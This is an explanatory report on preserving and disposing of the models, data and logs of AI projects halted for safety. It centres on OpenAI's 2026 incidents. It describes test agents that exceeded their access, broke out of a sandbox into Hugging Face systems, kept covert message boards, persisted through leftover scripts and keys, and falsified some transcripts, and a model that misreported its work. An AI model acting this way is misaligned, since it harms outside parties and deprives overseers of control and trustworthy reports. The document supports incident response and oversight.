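# What to do with the data, models and findings of an AI project stopped for safety reasons

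## What a stopped AI project leaves behind

An AI project stopped for safety reasons leaves behind the trained model, its training data, the code, the tests, records of what the model did, and the knowledge of the people who built it. For each of these, somebody has to decide who may have access, how long to keep it, whether to destroy it and what to tell the outside world.

There is no single accepted procedure for handling the data, models and findings of a stopped AI project. A developer has to piece one together from AI companies' policies, a few recent incidents, the law on evidence and personal data, data-security practice, and the experience of biologists, who faced similar decisions about dangerous organisms decades earlier. The problem became practical in 2026, when OpenAI halted or shelved work on several models because of what they could do or had already done.

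### Pauses, cancelled releases, mothballing and termination

Journalists use "paused", "scrapped" and "shelved" almost interchangeably for four different decisions. In a pause, the developer stops work but intends to resume it. In a cancelled release, the developer never makes the model public but may keep using it. In mothballing, the developer stops all use of the model but keeps its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In a termination, the developer ends the project permanently.

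The best-documented pause concerns Astra, a model that OpenAI was developing in mid-2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra under its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for model capabilities that could contribute to severe harm. A model earns that rating in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules and let the rest continue.

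Some training had already stopped for a different reason. In July, models that OpenAI was testing, which did not include Astra, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms the Critical rating and reports that the company restarted a large run on August 28 while still holding back some smaller experiments. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

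Less than four weeks passed between the warning and the launch. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already promising on the day of the warning to make the model "generally available". OpenAI did not have to decide what to do with Astra's data, model and findings, because it was going to need all of them.

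On September 28, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had been more deceptive in testing than the previous version and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. OpenAI continued the line of work and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

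Cancelling a release keeps a model from customers, but it does not oblige the company to delete the weights, restrict access to them or stop running them. Unreleased models can still be in use. OpenAI, for example, had rolled GPT-6 Astra out to its own staff weeks before launch. Mothballing goes further by ending internal use too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that it had switched off and encrypted the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, and closed it to researchers.

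None of these decisions terminated a project. After a termination, nobody in the company has a product reason to look after the project's data, models and findings, or even to remember where they all are.

### How often safety is the reason

Developers often abandon AI projects, mostly for mundane reasons. The fullest evidence comes from Chappidi and Singh's *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which defines abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system. They reviewed 160 sources, including academic papers, journalism and industry reports, sorted the causes they found into six categories, and then looked for those causes in two sets of real cases.

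One set came from a crowdsourced database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 mentioned a suspension, withdrawal or something similar, and 91 of those involved a system that had actually been abandoned. The other set came from a survey of 28 practitioners, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and 5 more that the respondents thought should have been.

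| Cause | What it covers | Incident cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Bias, privacy, misinformation, misuse and similar risks | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, employees, experts or activists | 45 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, liability, intellectual property | 37 | 1 |
| Development challenges | Poor data, weak performance, a badly posed problem | 23 | 14 |
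| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, no sponsor among the leadership | 10 | 9 |
| Resource constraints | Money, computing power, expertise, time | 4 | 9 |

A case can have several causes. These counts come from the paper's summary table. Some of the smaller numbers differ between the table and the running text (one gives 3 incident cases involving organisational dynamics, the other 10), but the contrast in the top row is far too large for this to matter.

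Neither figure is likely to be close to the truth about safety. The database collects AI harms, so it is naturally full of systems that harmed someone, and 77 of its 91 cases were already in public use when their owners abandoned them. The survey is small, and its respondents volunteered through professional networks. They described projects such as a chatbot for public-assistance applications and a tool to summarise notifications for programmers, which were not hazardous in the way Astra was.

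"Ethical concerns" is also a much wider category than safety. About half of the 81 incident cases involved bias and about half involved privacy or security, with some overlap. A model that could help someone build a weapon would come under "malicious actors and misuse", one of ten items on the list. Severe danger probably accounts for a small minority of abandoned projects, too few and too poorly recorded for anyone to estimate a percentage. Developers who face such a case will find few precedents.

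The stated reasons for stopping a project are not fully reliable either. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for spreading misinformation, but the university's spokesperson cited the cost of maintaining it as a reason for stopping it.

Developers also often revive abandoned systems. Chappidi and Singh had to drop many candidate cases because the owner had only moved, delayed or adjusted the system. Uber, for example, suspended its vehicles in Tempe but carried on in Pittsburgh. Many survey respondents expected their organisations to return to the project given more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh recommend that developers write down the conditions under which anyone may revive an abandoned system. That seems like a bare minimum for a project stopped as hazardous, since the developer can change its mind about a "permanent" stop, and whatever it keeps makes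 restarting easier.

### The inventory

The remains differ a great deal in what they allow a holder to do and in how easily they spread.

| Remains | What a holder can do with them | How easily they copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on suitable hardware, adapt it, combine it with other systems | Very easily: a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive |
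| Checkpoints (saved copies of a model at one point in its training) | Everything the weights allow, and often resume training from that point | Easily, though the files are larger; a long run leaves many of them |
| Training data | Train a similar model; read any personal or dangerous material inside | Easily, apart from sheer size; parts often exist elsewhere |
| Code | Repeat the training, given data and hardware | Very easily, and copies often sit on staff laptops |
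| Test suites | Measure a dangerous capability, or train a model towards it | Very easily |
| Logs | Reconstruct what the model did; read any attack methods or private data they contain | Easily, but routine clean-ups also erase them easily |
| Outputs | Use whatever the model made; train an imitation of the model | Very easily: one output may fit in an email |
| Findings | Learn what is possible and which approaches work | By word of mouth |
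| Staff knowledge | Rebuild much of the project somewhere else | Slowly, through conversation and hiring; nobody can delete it |

Weights come first because they can be used almost on their own. When OpenAI was preparing a model for public download in 2025, ActuIA pointed out that developers could run and adapt it without the training data or the full source code. A thief could do the same with stolen weights, and would also escape most of the developer's safeguards. OpenAI protects Astra with refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen requests, and later checks for abuse. A copy of the weights includes only the refusals, which further training can erode.

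Outputs are easier to overlook. In expert-led tests, Astra built a complete attack that broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath. In a separate benchmark, it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. An attack like that works without Astra, so it would remain as dangerous after the model was deleted, until somebody fixed the flaws.

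Test suites can also be reused. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the evaluation its models had been running into a trap, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the break-in, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when running without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI could make this comparison only because it had kept the tasks. A suite that leaks is much less useful, because later models may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI wrote 20 new problems for Astra for this reason.

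A complete inventory also has to include derivatives, meaning models or datasets made from an original by further training, compression or imitation of its outputs. A developer can delete the original and still have its abilities on several machines under other names.

### Three kinds of hazard

OpenAI distinguishes two ways Astra could do severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The privacy cases in Chappidi and Singh add a third hazard, harm to the people whose data a developer used, and each of the three needs its own handling.

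Preventing misuse means controlling who holds a copy. Encryption, locked storage and careful vetting of staff help equally with weights, exploit code and a notebook of promising methods.

Harmful action by the model itself is a different risk, because stored weights do nothing until someone runs them, and that person need not mean any harm. The Hugging Face break-in grew out of one of OpenAI's own internal evaluations. Vetting people does little against this risk. It depends on which networks, tools and passwords the model can reach and whether anyone is watching. OpenAI notes that a model can cause harm this way during internal development as well as after release. The risk is the same when a safety team runs a terminated model to study it.

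Neither approach resolves the complaint of people whose data a company took without permission. They object to the company having the data at all, so better security doesn't help them. The usual remedy is to delete the data, and the company may also have to delete the model trained on it.

One project can present all of these hazards at once, and the remedies then conflict. For example, logs of private conversations may be the best evidence of why a model misbehaved, while the people in those conversations want them deleted.

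### Two mistakes that nobody can undo

Most mistakes in handling what a stopped project leaves behind can be fixed. A developer that restricts access too tightly can relax the restrictions, and one that publishes too little can publish more later. The two mistakes a developer can't undo are releasing something dangerous and destroying something that people turn out to need.

In July 2025, Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's downloadable model for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. A leaked dataset or a published method can't be pulled back either.

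People can destroy a project's records without meaning to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in early July 2026, engineers rebuilding a damaged server also cleared the messages that AI agents had been leaving there for one another, before the people leading the response understood what those messages meant. OpenAI later used other surviving records to work out much of why the agents had behaved as they did. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

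Keeping everything in secure storage is the obvious first move, and it avoids both mistakes for a while. But each year in storage gives someone another chance to steal the weights, which would amount to an unintended release, and gives new management another chance to revive the project.

The risk of regret also varies by item, and it can be higher for logs, which cost almost nothing to keep, than for weights, the most expensive thing a project makes. A developer that still has the data, the code and the computing power can train a similar model again, though not an identical one, but nobody can recreate the logs.

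## The first days: stopping work and preserving evidence

When a developer stops a hazardous project, its first job is to make sure that nothing is still running and that no records get lost. It needs to disconnect any model that is still on a network and save the logs right away, because many systems delete logs automatically. Decisions about what to keep, destroy or publish can wait for weeks.

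### The order of the first steps

These steps are ordinary practice for responding to a security breach, adapted to an AI model:

1. Stop every training run, test and agent (a model running with tools that let it act on computers) that involves the model, including scheduled jobs that would start later. If possible, freeze a running machine instead of switching it off, because the contents of its memory disappear with the power.
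2. Revoke the passwords, keys and access tokens that the model could have used, and close any accounts that it created.
3. Cut the affected machines off from the internet and from the rest of the company's network.
4. Suspend automatic deletion of logs, messages, temporary files and old checkpoints. If nobody knows yet which systems matter, suspend it everywhere.
5. Copy the logs and the state of each system to storage that neither the model nor the project team can alter.
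6. Record a fingerprint of every copied file, and write down who has handled each item.
7. Put one named person in charge, with the power to overrule the project's own staff.
8. List every copy of the weights, data and code, and everyone who holds one.

Stopping the agents, revoking credentials and cutting the network come first because they limit the harm, even if the company loses some evidence by acting fast. A second person can suspend deletion at the same time. Appointing someone to take charge is late in the list only because the emergency steps shouldn't wait for it. A well-prepared company chooses that person in advance.

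Automatic deletion is easy to forget. In the case described below, OpenAI eventually traced the first stray file its agents had written on an internal server to April 20, 2026, 91 days before it discovered what they had gone on to do. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost that record the day before it had a reason to look.

### How OpenAI missed the warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The dates below for the break-in come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

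| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff let the test run on |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server, took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
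| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, not knowing whose AI was responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| July 23 | OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the main model's family and locked down the weights |
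| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model; it also stopped its derivatives |
| July 29 | OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down |

On June 27, the responders traced the alert to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that the agents were using the internal server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the incident among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The mistake is understandable, since a model hacking during a hacking test can look like the test working as planned.

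Stopping that test would probably not have prevented the break-in by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched on or after July 7. But it would have given OpenAI two weeks to find out why agents that were supposed to be isolated were talking to one another.

OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof. Staff on call are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from the company's monitors is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. The June 27 alert was not a false alarm, so under the new rule the test should have stopped that day.

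The events of July 5 are more troubling because OpenAI took several of the right steps and the break-in still followed. The team leading the response didn't know what the internal team had seen in May. Rebuilding the server cleared the agents' messages from the live system. The tests resumed two days after the shutdown, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new message board.

The cleanup damaged the evidence less than it might have, because OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage. The company could later date the first message on that server to 17:06 UTC on May 12. But in early July, nobody at the company had read the messages before the tests restarted.

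On July 20, responders made better use of the evidence they had saved. The agents had been storing files in someone else's account on an outside service, where the public could access them. OpenAI removed the files from public view but preserved them, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in, which helped show that the two companies were investigating the same event. If OpenAI had deleted the files, it would have lost one of its best clues.

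### Reconstructing what happened

Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had done without knowing who it was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff ran AI models over the complete log of the attacker's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. The models helped them rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

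Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial providers' models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. That also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A developer stopping a dangerous project could easily face the same problem, so it should choose and test a model for log analysis in advance.

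OpenAI's reconstruction was much larger. The company brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to check its findings, and invited METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95% of these ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

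Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the temporary machines the agents ran on had been resetting and wiping their recent history. The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, which is good coverage for an event nobody had planned to record.

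### File fingerprints and chain of custody

Copies of records are of limited use as evidence unless someone can show that they haven't changed since they were made. A file fingerprint, or hash, makes this possible. It is a short string that a program computes from a file's entire contents. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the string is 64 characters long whether the file is a one-line note or two terabytes of weights. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single character produces a completely different one.

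There are 2^256 possible fingerprints, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so an altered file has a negligible chance of having the same fingerprint as the original by accident. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a match on purpose. At one gigabyte per second, a computer can fingerprint two terabytes in about 33 minutes.

To check a file a year later, an investigator computes its fingerprint again and compares it with the recorded one. This works only if nobody could have changed the record too, so the list of fingerprints must be out of the project team's reach. One simple precaution is to fingerprint the list itself and give that fingerprint to an outside lawyer or auditor. It reveals nothing useful about the model, but the company can no longer swap a file and change the list to match without being detected.

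A chain of custody is a written record of what each item is, which machine it came from, who copied it and when, its fingerprint, and every later transfer between people. If a transcript is missing an hour of activity, the record helps an investigator work out whether the hour was missing from the start or disappeared later, and who had the file in between.

Fingerprints identify only exact copies of a model. If someone compresses the weights, trains the model a little further or saves it in another format, the fingerprint changes completely, so a search for matching fingerprints will miss every altered version. Encryption also changes the fingerprint, so staff should fingerprint the weights before encrypting them.

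A fingerprint also can't show that a record was accurate when the fingerprint was taken. The OpenAI agents falsified some of their own transcripts. At least 96 of the transcripts that the outside researchers examined, about 7%, contained entries that misstated an action or its result. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read the transcripts and fail them for cheating. All the falsified entries that the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. The researchers found no case of an agent erasing its earlier history, but they could not rule it out. The agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems by July 19, and OpenAI copied the messages on July 20. A fingerprint taken on July 20 would show only that nobody had changed the file since then.

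Axios reported that the agents could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Logs may not be safe from a model that has reached the systems around them, so developers should copy evidence to separate storage early.

### Who controls the evidence

The people who ran a project know the most about it and have the most to lose from an investigation. They may delete an embarrassing message, or hand over only the files they consider relevant. The person in charge of the evidence should therefore come from outside the project and report to someone other than its manager.

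The same difficulty arises between a company and outside investigators. OpenAI set the dates for the METR and Redwood study, agreed on its questions, supplied the data, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. The study did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or the compromise of its internal systems after July 13. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that, when drafting, it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

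Despite these restrictions, OpenAI gave the researchers substantial data. It first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. After the researchers pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much broader set. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in the new set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it.

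The researchers had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Using an unrelated model, as Hugging Face did, at least avoids relying on a model to analyse an incident it took part in.

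The study therefore gives strong independent evidence about how the agents behaved between July 7 and 13, but the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of the June 27 decision and the shutdown in late July. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. Instructions are easy to overlook in a collection of logs, but an investigator needs them to judge whether a model was disobeying or doing what someone had asked.

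### The mothballed model

By July 28, OpenAI had switched off and encrypted the main model, which it described that day as an internal research prototype that "was never intended for public release". The word "mothballed" is The Stack's paraphrase of the company, in *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*.

According to the technical report, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the whole model family to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations, and began replacing the encryption keys.

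OpenAI has not made public:

- who holds the keys, and whether one person can unlock the weights alone
- where the restricted storage is, and whether it has any connection to a network
- how many copies remain, including backups
- how long the company will keep them
- who could approve running the model again, and for what purpose

Some of this secrecy is sensible, because revealing where the weights are stored would help a thief. But OpenAI could disclose how many people must agree before anyone unlocks them, or when it will next review whether to keep them, without making theft easier. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the weights are carefully guarded or just kept in an encrypted folder that a few managers can open.

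The shutdown also left a checkpoint running, which OpenAI shut down on July 29. It came to light six days after the reported shutdown of the model family and a day after the public statement that the prototype was out of use. OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic". A model that hardly anyone uses leaves few traces in activity logs, so searching for busy machines is a poor way to find it. Staff should also search storage, where weights are easy to spot because of their size, and ask every team what it has copied or built from the model.

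Agents can also leave behind scripts and credentials that still work after the agents have stopped. Some agents in the July tests had set up automatic scripts that sent information to other agents after their own runs had ended. On July 19, agents from a different unreleased model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in an internal server, and used them to regain administrator access. Staff should copy anything like this as evidence, remove the original from the live system and revoke any credentials in it.

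### The NIST guidance on switching systems off

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines for organisations that build or use AI. It says an organisation should have procedures for decommissioning AI systems without creating new risks (Govern 1.7) and should decide who is responsible for deactivating a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use (Manage 2.4).

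NIST warns in *Govern*, under Govern 1.7, that "irregular or indiscriminate" deletion of models may increase an organisation's risk, for instance because investigators may need them later. It suggests that organisations decide in advance where to keep retired models and related material, and for how long. Its advice in *Manage*, under Manage 2.4, includes preserving material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, looking for the root cause of the failure, and setting criteria that a system must meet before it goes back into use.

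OpenAI's response looks uneven by these standards. It preserved material on July 5 and July 20, but it restarted its tests on July 7 before it understood the root cause. After the incident, it was still working out who had the authority to pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. OpenAI might have found the forgotten checkpoint sooner with an inventory of AI systems, which NIST lists as Govern 1.6. NIST recommends making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory and warns that a partial one may have little value.

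The guidance is less helpful for a project that is itself dangerous. It gives no order for the steps and no deadlines. NIST suggests that organisations may store retired models in the same inventory as active ones, which is reasonable for a program that scores loan applications. For a model that can break into other companies' systems, the inventory should contain only a record of the weights, and the weights themselves should be kept somewhere much harder to access. NIST also lists usernames and passwords among the material an organisation may need to preserve. Organisations should disable these before storing them. NIST is revising the framework, so some of this may change.

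### Why nobody should delete anything yet

It is almost always a mistake to delete a model in the first days after discovering that it is dangerous, even if the company later decides to destroy the weights.

Nobody knows at this point which records will matter, as OpenAI found with the messages it cleared in early July. The company may also have a legal duty to keep evidence. Several US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena.

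The model itself is also evidence. Transcripts show what it did on one occasion, but investigators may have to run it to find out what it would do under other conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. METR couldn't run the OpenAI prototype, which was already locked away, and OpenAI told the researchers that its own staff couldn't use it either. Their study does not address whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. OpenAI kept the weights, so it can still let someone investigate that.

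Early deletion would also be incomplete. If a developer destroys the weights before listing all the copies, any copies it has forgotten will remain, unguarded. It will also lose the original, which it may need to check whether a suspicious file found later is derived from it.

Disconnecting the storage from every network protects the model's weights from theft almost as quickly as deleting them, and the developer can still delete them a month later. Theft is the best argument for immediate deletion, and it is a real risk, particularly while an intruder or a misbehaving model still has access to the company's systems. But deletion does nothing about a copy that has already been taken outside the company.

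## What the law requires to be kept or deleted

The main US and EU rules on releasing AI models and reporting incidents don't deal specifically with a dangerous model whose developer has stopped the project, so what the developer may delete depends mostly on older law. Rules on evidence can require it to keep almost anything, including the weights, for as long as a lawsuit or investigation lasts. Data protection law can require it to delete personal data, and sometimes the model trained on that data.

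When a duty to keep an item conflicts with a duty to delete it, the safest course is usually to stop using the item, store it securely, and delete it only after the court or agency that might require it has agreed in writing.

### Legal holds and obstruction

A legal hold is a duty to preserve material that may be evidence. In the US it starts when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation, which may be well before either begins. If a model has harmed someone outside the company, the hold probably starts no later than the day the company learns of the harm.

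Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence in a federal civil case. If the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and it can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. If the company meant to keep the evidence from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or rule against the company.

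Destroying evidence can also be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or conceals a "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The full text, on FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1519*, also covers acts done in "contemplation" of an investigation, so a person can commit the offence before any subpoena arrives. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed a fisherman's conviction under this law for throwing undersized fish overboard, because it read "tangible object" to cover only things used to record or preserve information. A drive full of model weights fits that definition, so the ruling wouldn't help someone who wiped one.

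Whether deletion counts as obstruction depends largely on intent. The Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, a model instruction for juries in the western US, requires prosecutors to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted knowingly, and the statute also requires that the defendant meant to obstruct. A company that destroys weights because it fears theft does not commit this offence. But a jury would have to infer the purpose from emails and timing, and a deletion the week before a subpoena looks bad whatever the motive. A company with a real safety reason should write it down before deleting anything and have an outside lawyer review it.

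### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies faced this problem on October 14, 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent each of them a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

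The FTC has not published the demands, so outsiders don't know whether they cover model weights or only documents about models. The agency's standard instructions require recipients to suspend routine destruction of anything relevant, including material that a contractor holds. OpenAI should therefore assume that it must keep the mothballed prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, unless the FTC agrees otherwise. That model's behaviour would be a large part of an investigation of "security incidents".

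An item can also be under more than one legal hold. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. The lawsuit concerns a released product and different records, but it overlaps with the FTC's demands where OpenAI made general statements about its safety testing. OpenAI can delete an item only when every hold on it has ended, so someone has to track which holds cover each item in the inventory.

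In October 2026 President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chairman co-chairs, announced that AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents and remediate them. Remediation may include retraining a model or rebuilding a server, and both can destroy evidence. A company can remediate and still preserve the evidence by copying the affected system first, which is one more reason to have the storage ready in advance.

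A legal hold can also override a company's privacy promises. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even where users had asked for deletion or where privacy laws might require it. OpenAI, which normally deleted such chats within 30 days, objected but had to keep saving new logs until late September.

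### Record-keeping rules in AI laws

The AI-specific laws mostly require companies to keep paperwork, and they leave wide gaps for models that never reach the market.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long | Application date | Never-released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Documentation of a high-risk system | 10 years after release or first use | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Exempt during research and testing |
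| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The system in its original state, until authorities know of any investigation that would alter it | No fixed period | August 2, 2026, though the high-risk categories come later | Exempt |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Model documentation; records of serious incidents | 10 years; at least 5 years | August 2, 2025, for the underlying duties | Mostly exempt |
| California SB 53 | Full versions of safety documents published with redactions | 5 years | January 1, 2026 | Partly covered |
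| New York RAISE Act | Safety records | As the amended Act provides | January 1, 2027 | Partly covered |

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems as "high-risk" based on their use. The category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and other sensitive decisions, as well as safety components of some products. A powerful model for finding software flaws is not automatically high-risk under the Act, however dangerous it may be.

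According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep technical documentation, quality management records and several official certificates. It does not require the provider to keep the weights. Member states must decide how the documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. Article 19 requires providers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

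Companies have more time to prepare for these rules than the original Act gave them. The EU amended it in July 2026, and Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for systems inside products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its preamble that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Summaries from before the summer of 2026 still give the old dates of August 2, 2026, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2027, for systems inside products.

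Article 73 is more useful for the first days of an incident. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

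Switching the system off or copying it doesn't breach this rule. Retraining the model to see whether the fault goes away would, if the provider did so without first telling the authorities. Deletion is less clear, because the provision refers to investigations that alter the system, and deletion may not count as an investigation. But the same paragraph requires the provider to cooperate with the authorities, who are unlikely to accept that it did so if it destroyed the system they wanted to examine.

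*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the amendment left Article 73 under the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 probably has little effect before then.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under other articles. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that developers of the most capable ones report serious incidents under Article 55 instead. Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help them comply with these duties. Signatories agree to keep model documentation for 10 years after release and incident records for at least 5 years. They also agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. A signatory that has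 withdrawn a model therefore has to keep any unpublished weights secure until it deletes them, even if nobody uses the model any more.

### Where research is exempt

Most of the AI Act does not apply to a developer that stops a project before release. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption also covers research aimed at a product, according to *Recital 25* in the Act's preamble. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

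The exemption in Article 2(8) has limits that a developer could easily miss. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use, so a company whose staff use an unreleased model for ordinary work may already have lost the exemption. Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as something planned, so it is unclear whether a test that was supposed to stay isolated would count after the model broke out of it.

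Data protection law applies throughout, and the AI Act does not change it (Article 2(7)). A company that the Act does not require to keep a file for ten years may therefore still have to delete personal data from the same project.

California's SB 53, which governs developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, has no general exemption for research. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new model, but it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If a developer publishes a safety document with parts removed, it must keep the removed information for five years. It would also be wise to keep the test results behind the document,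 since the law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and the results may be the developer's only defence against a claim that it made one.

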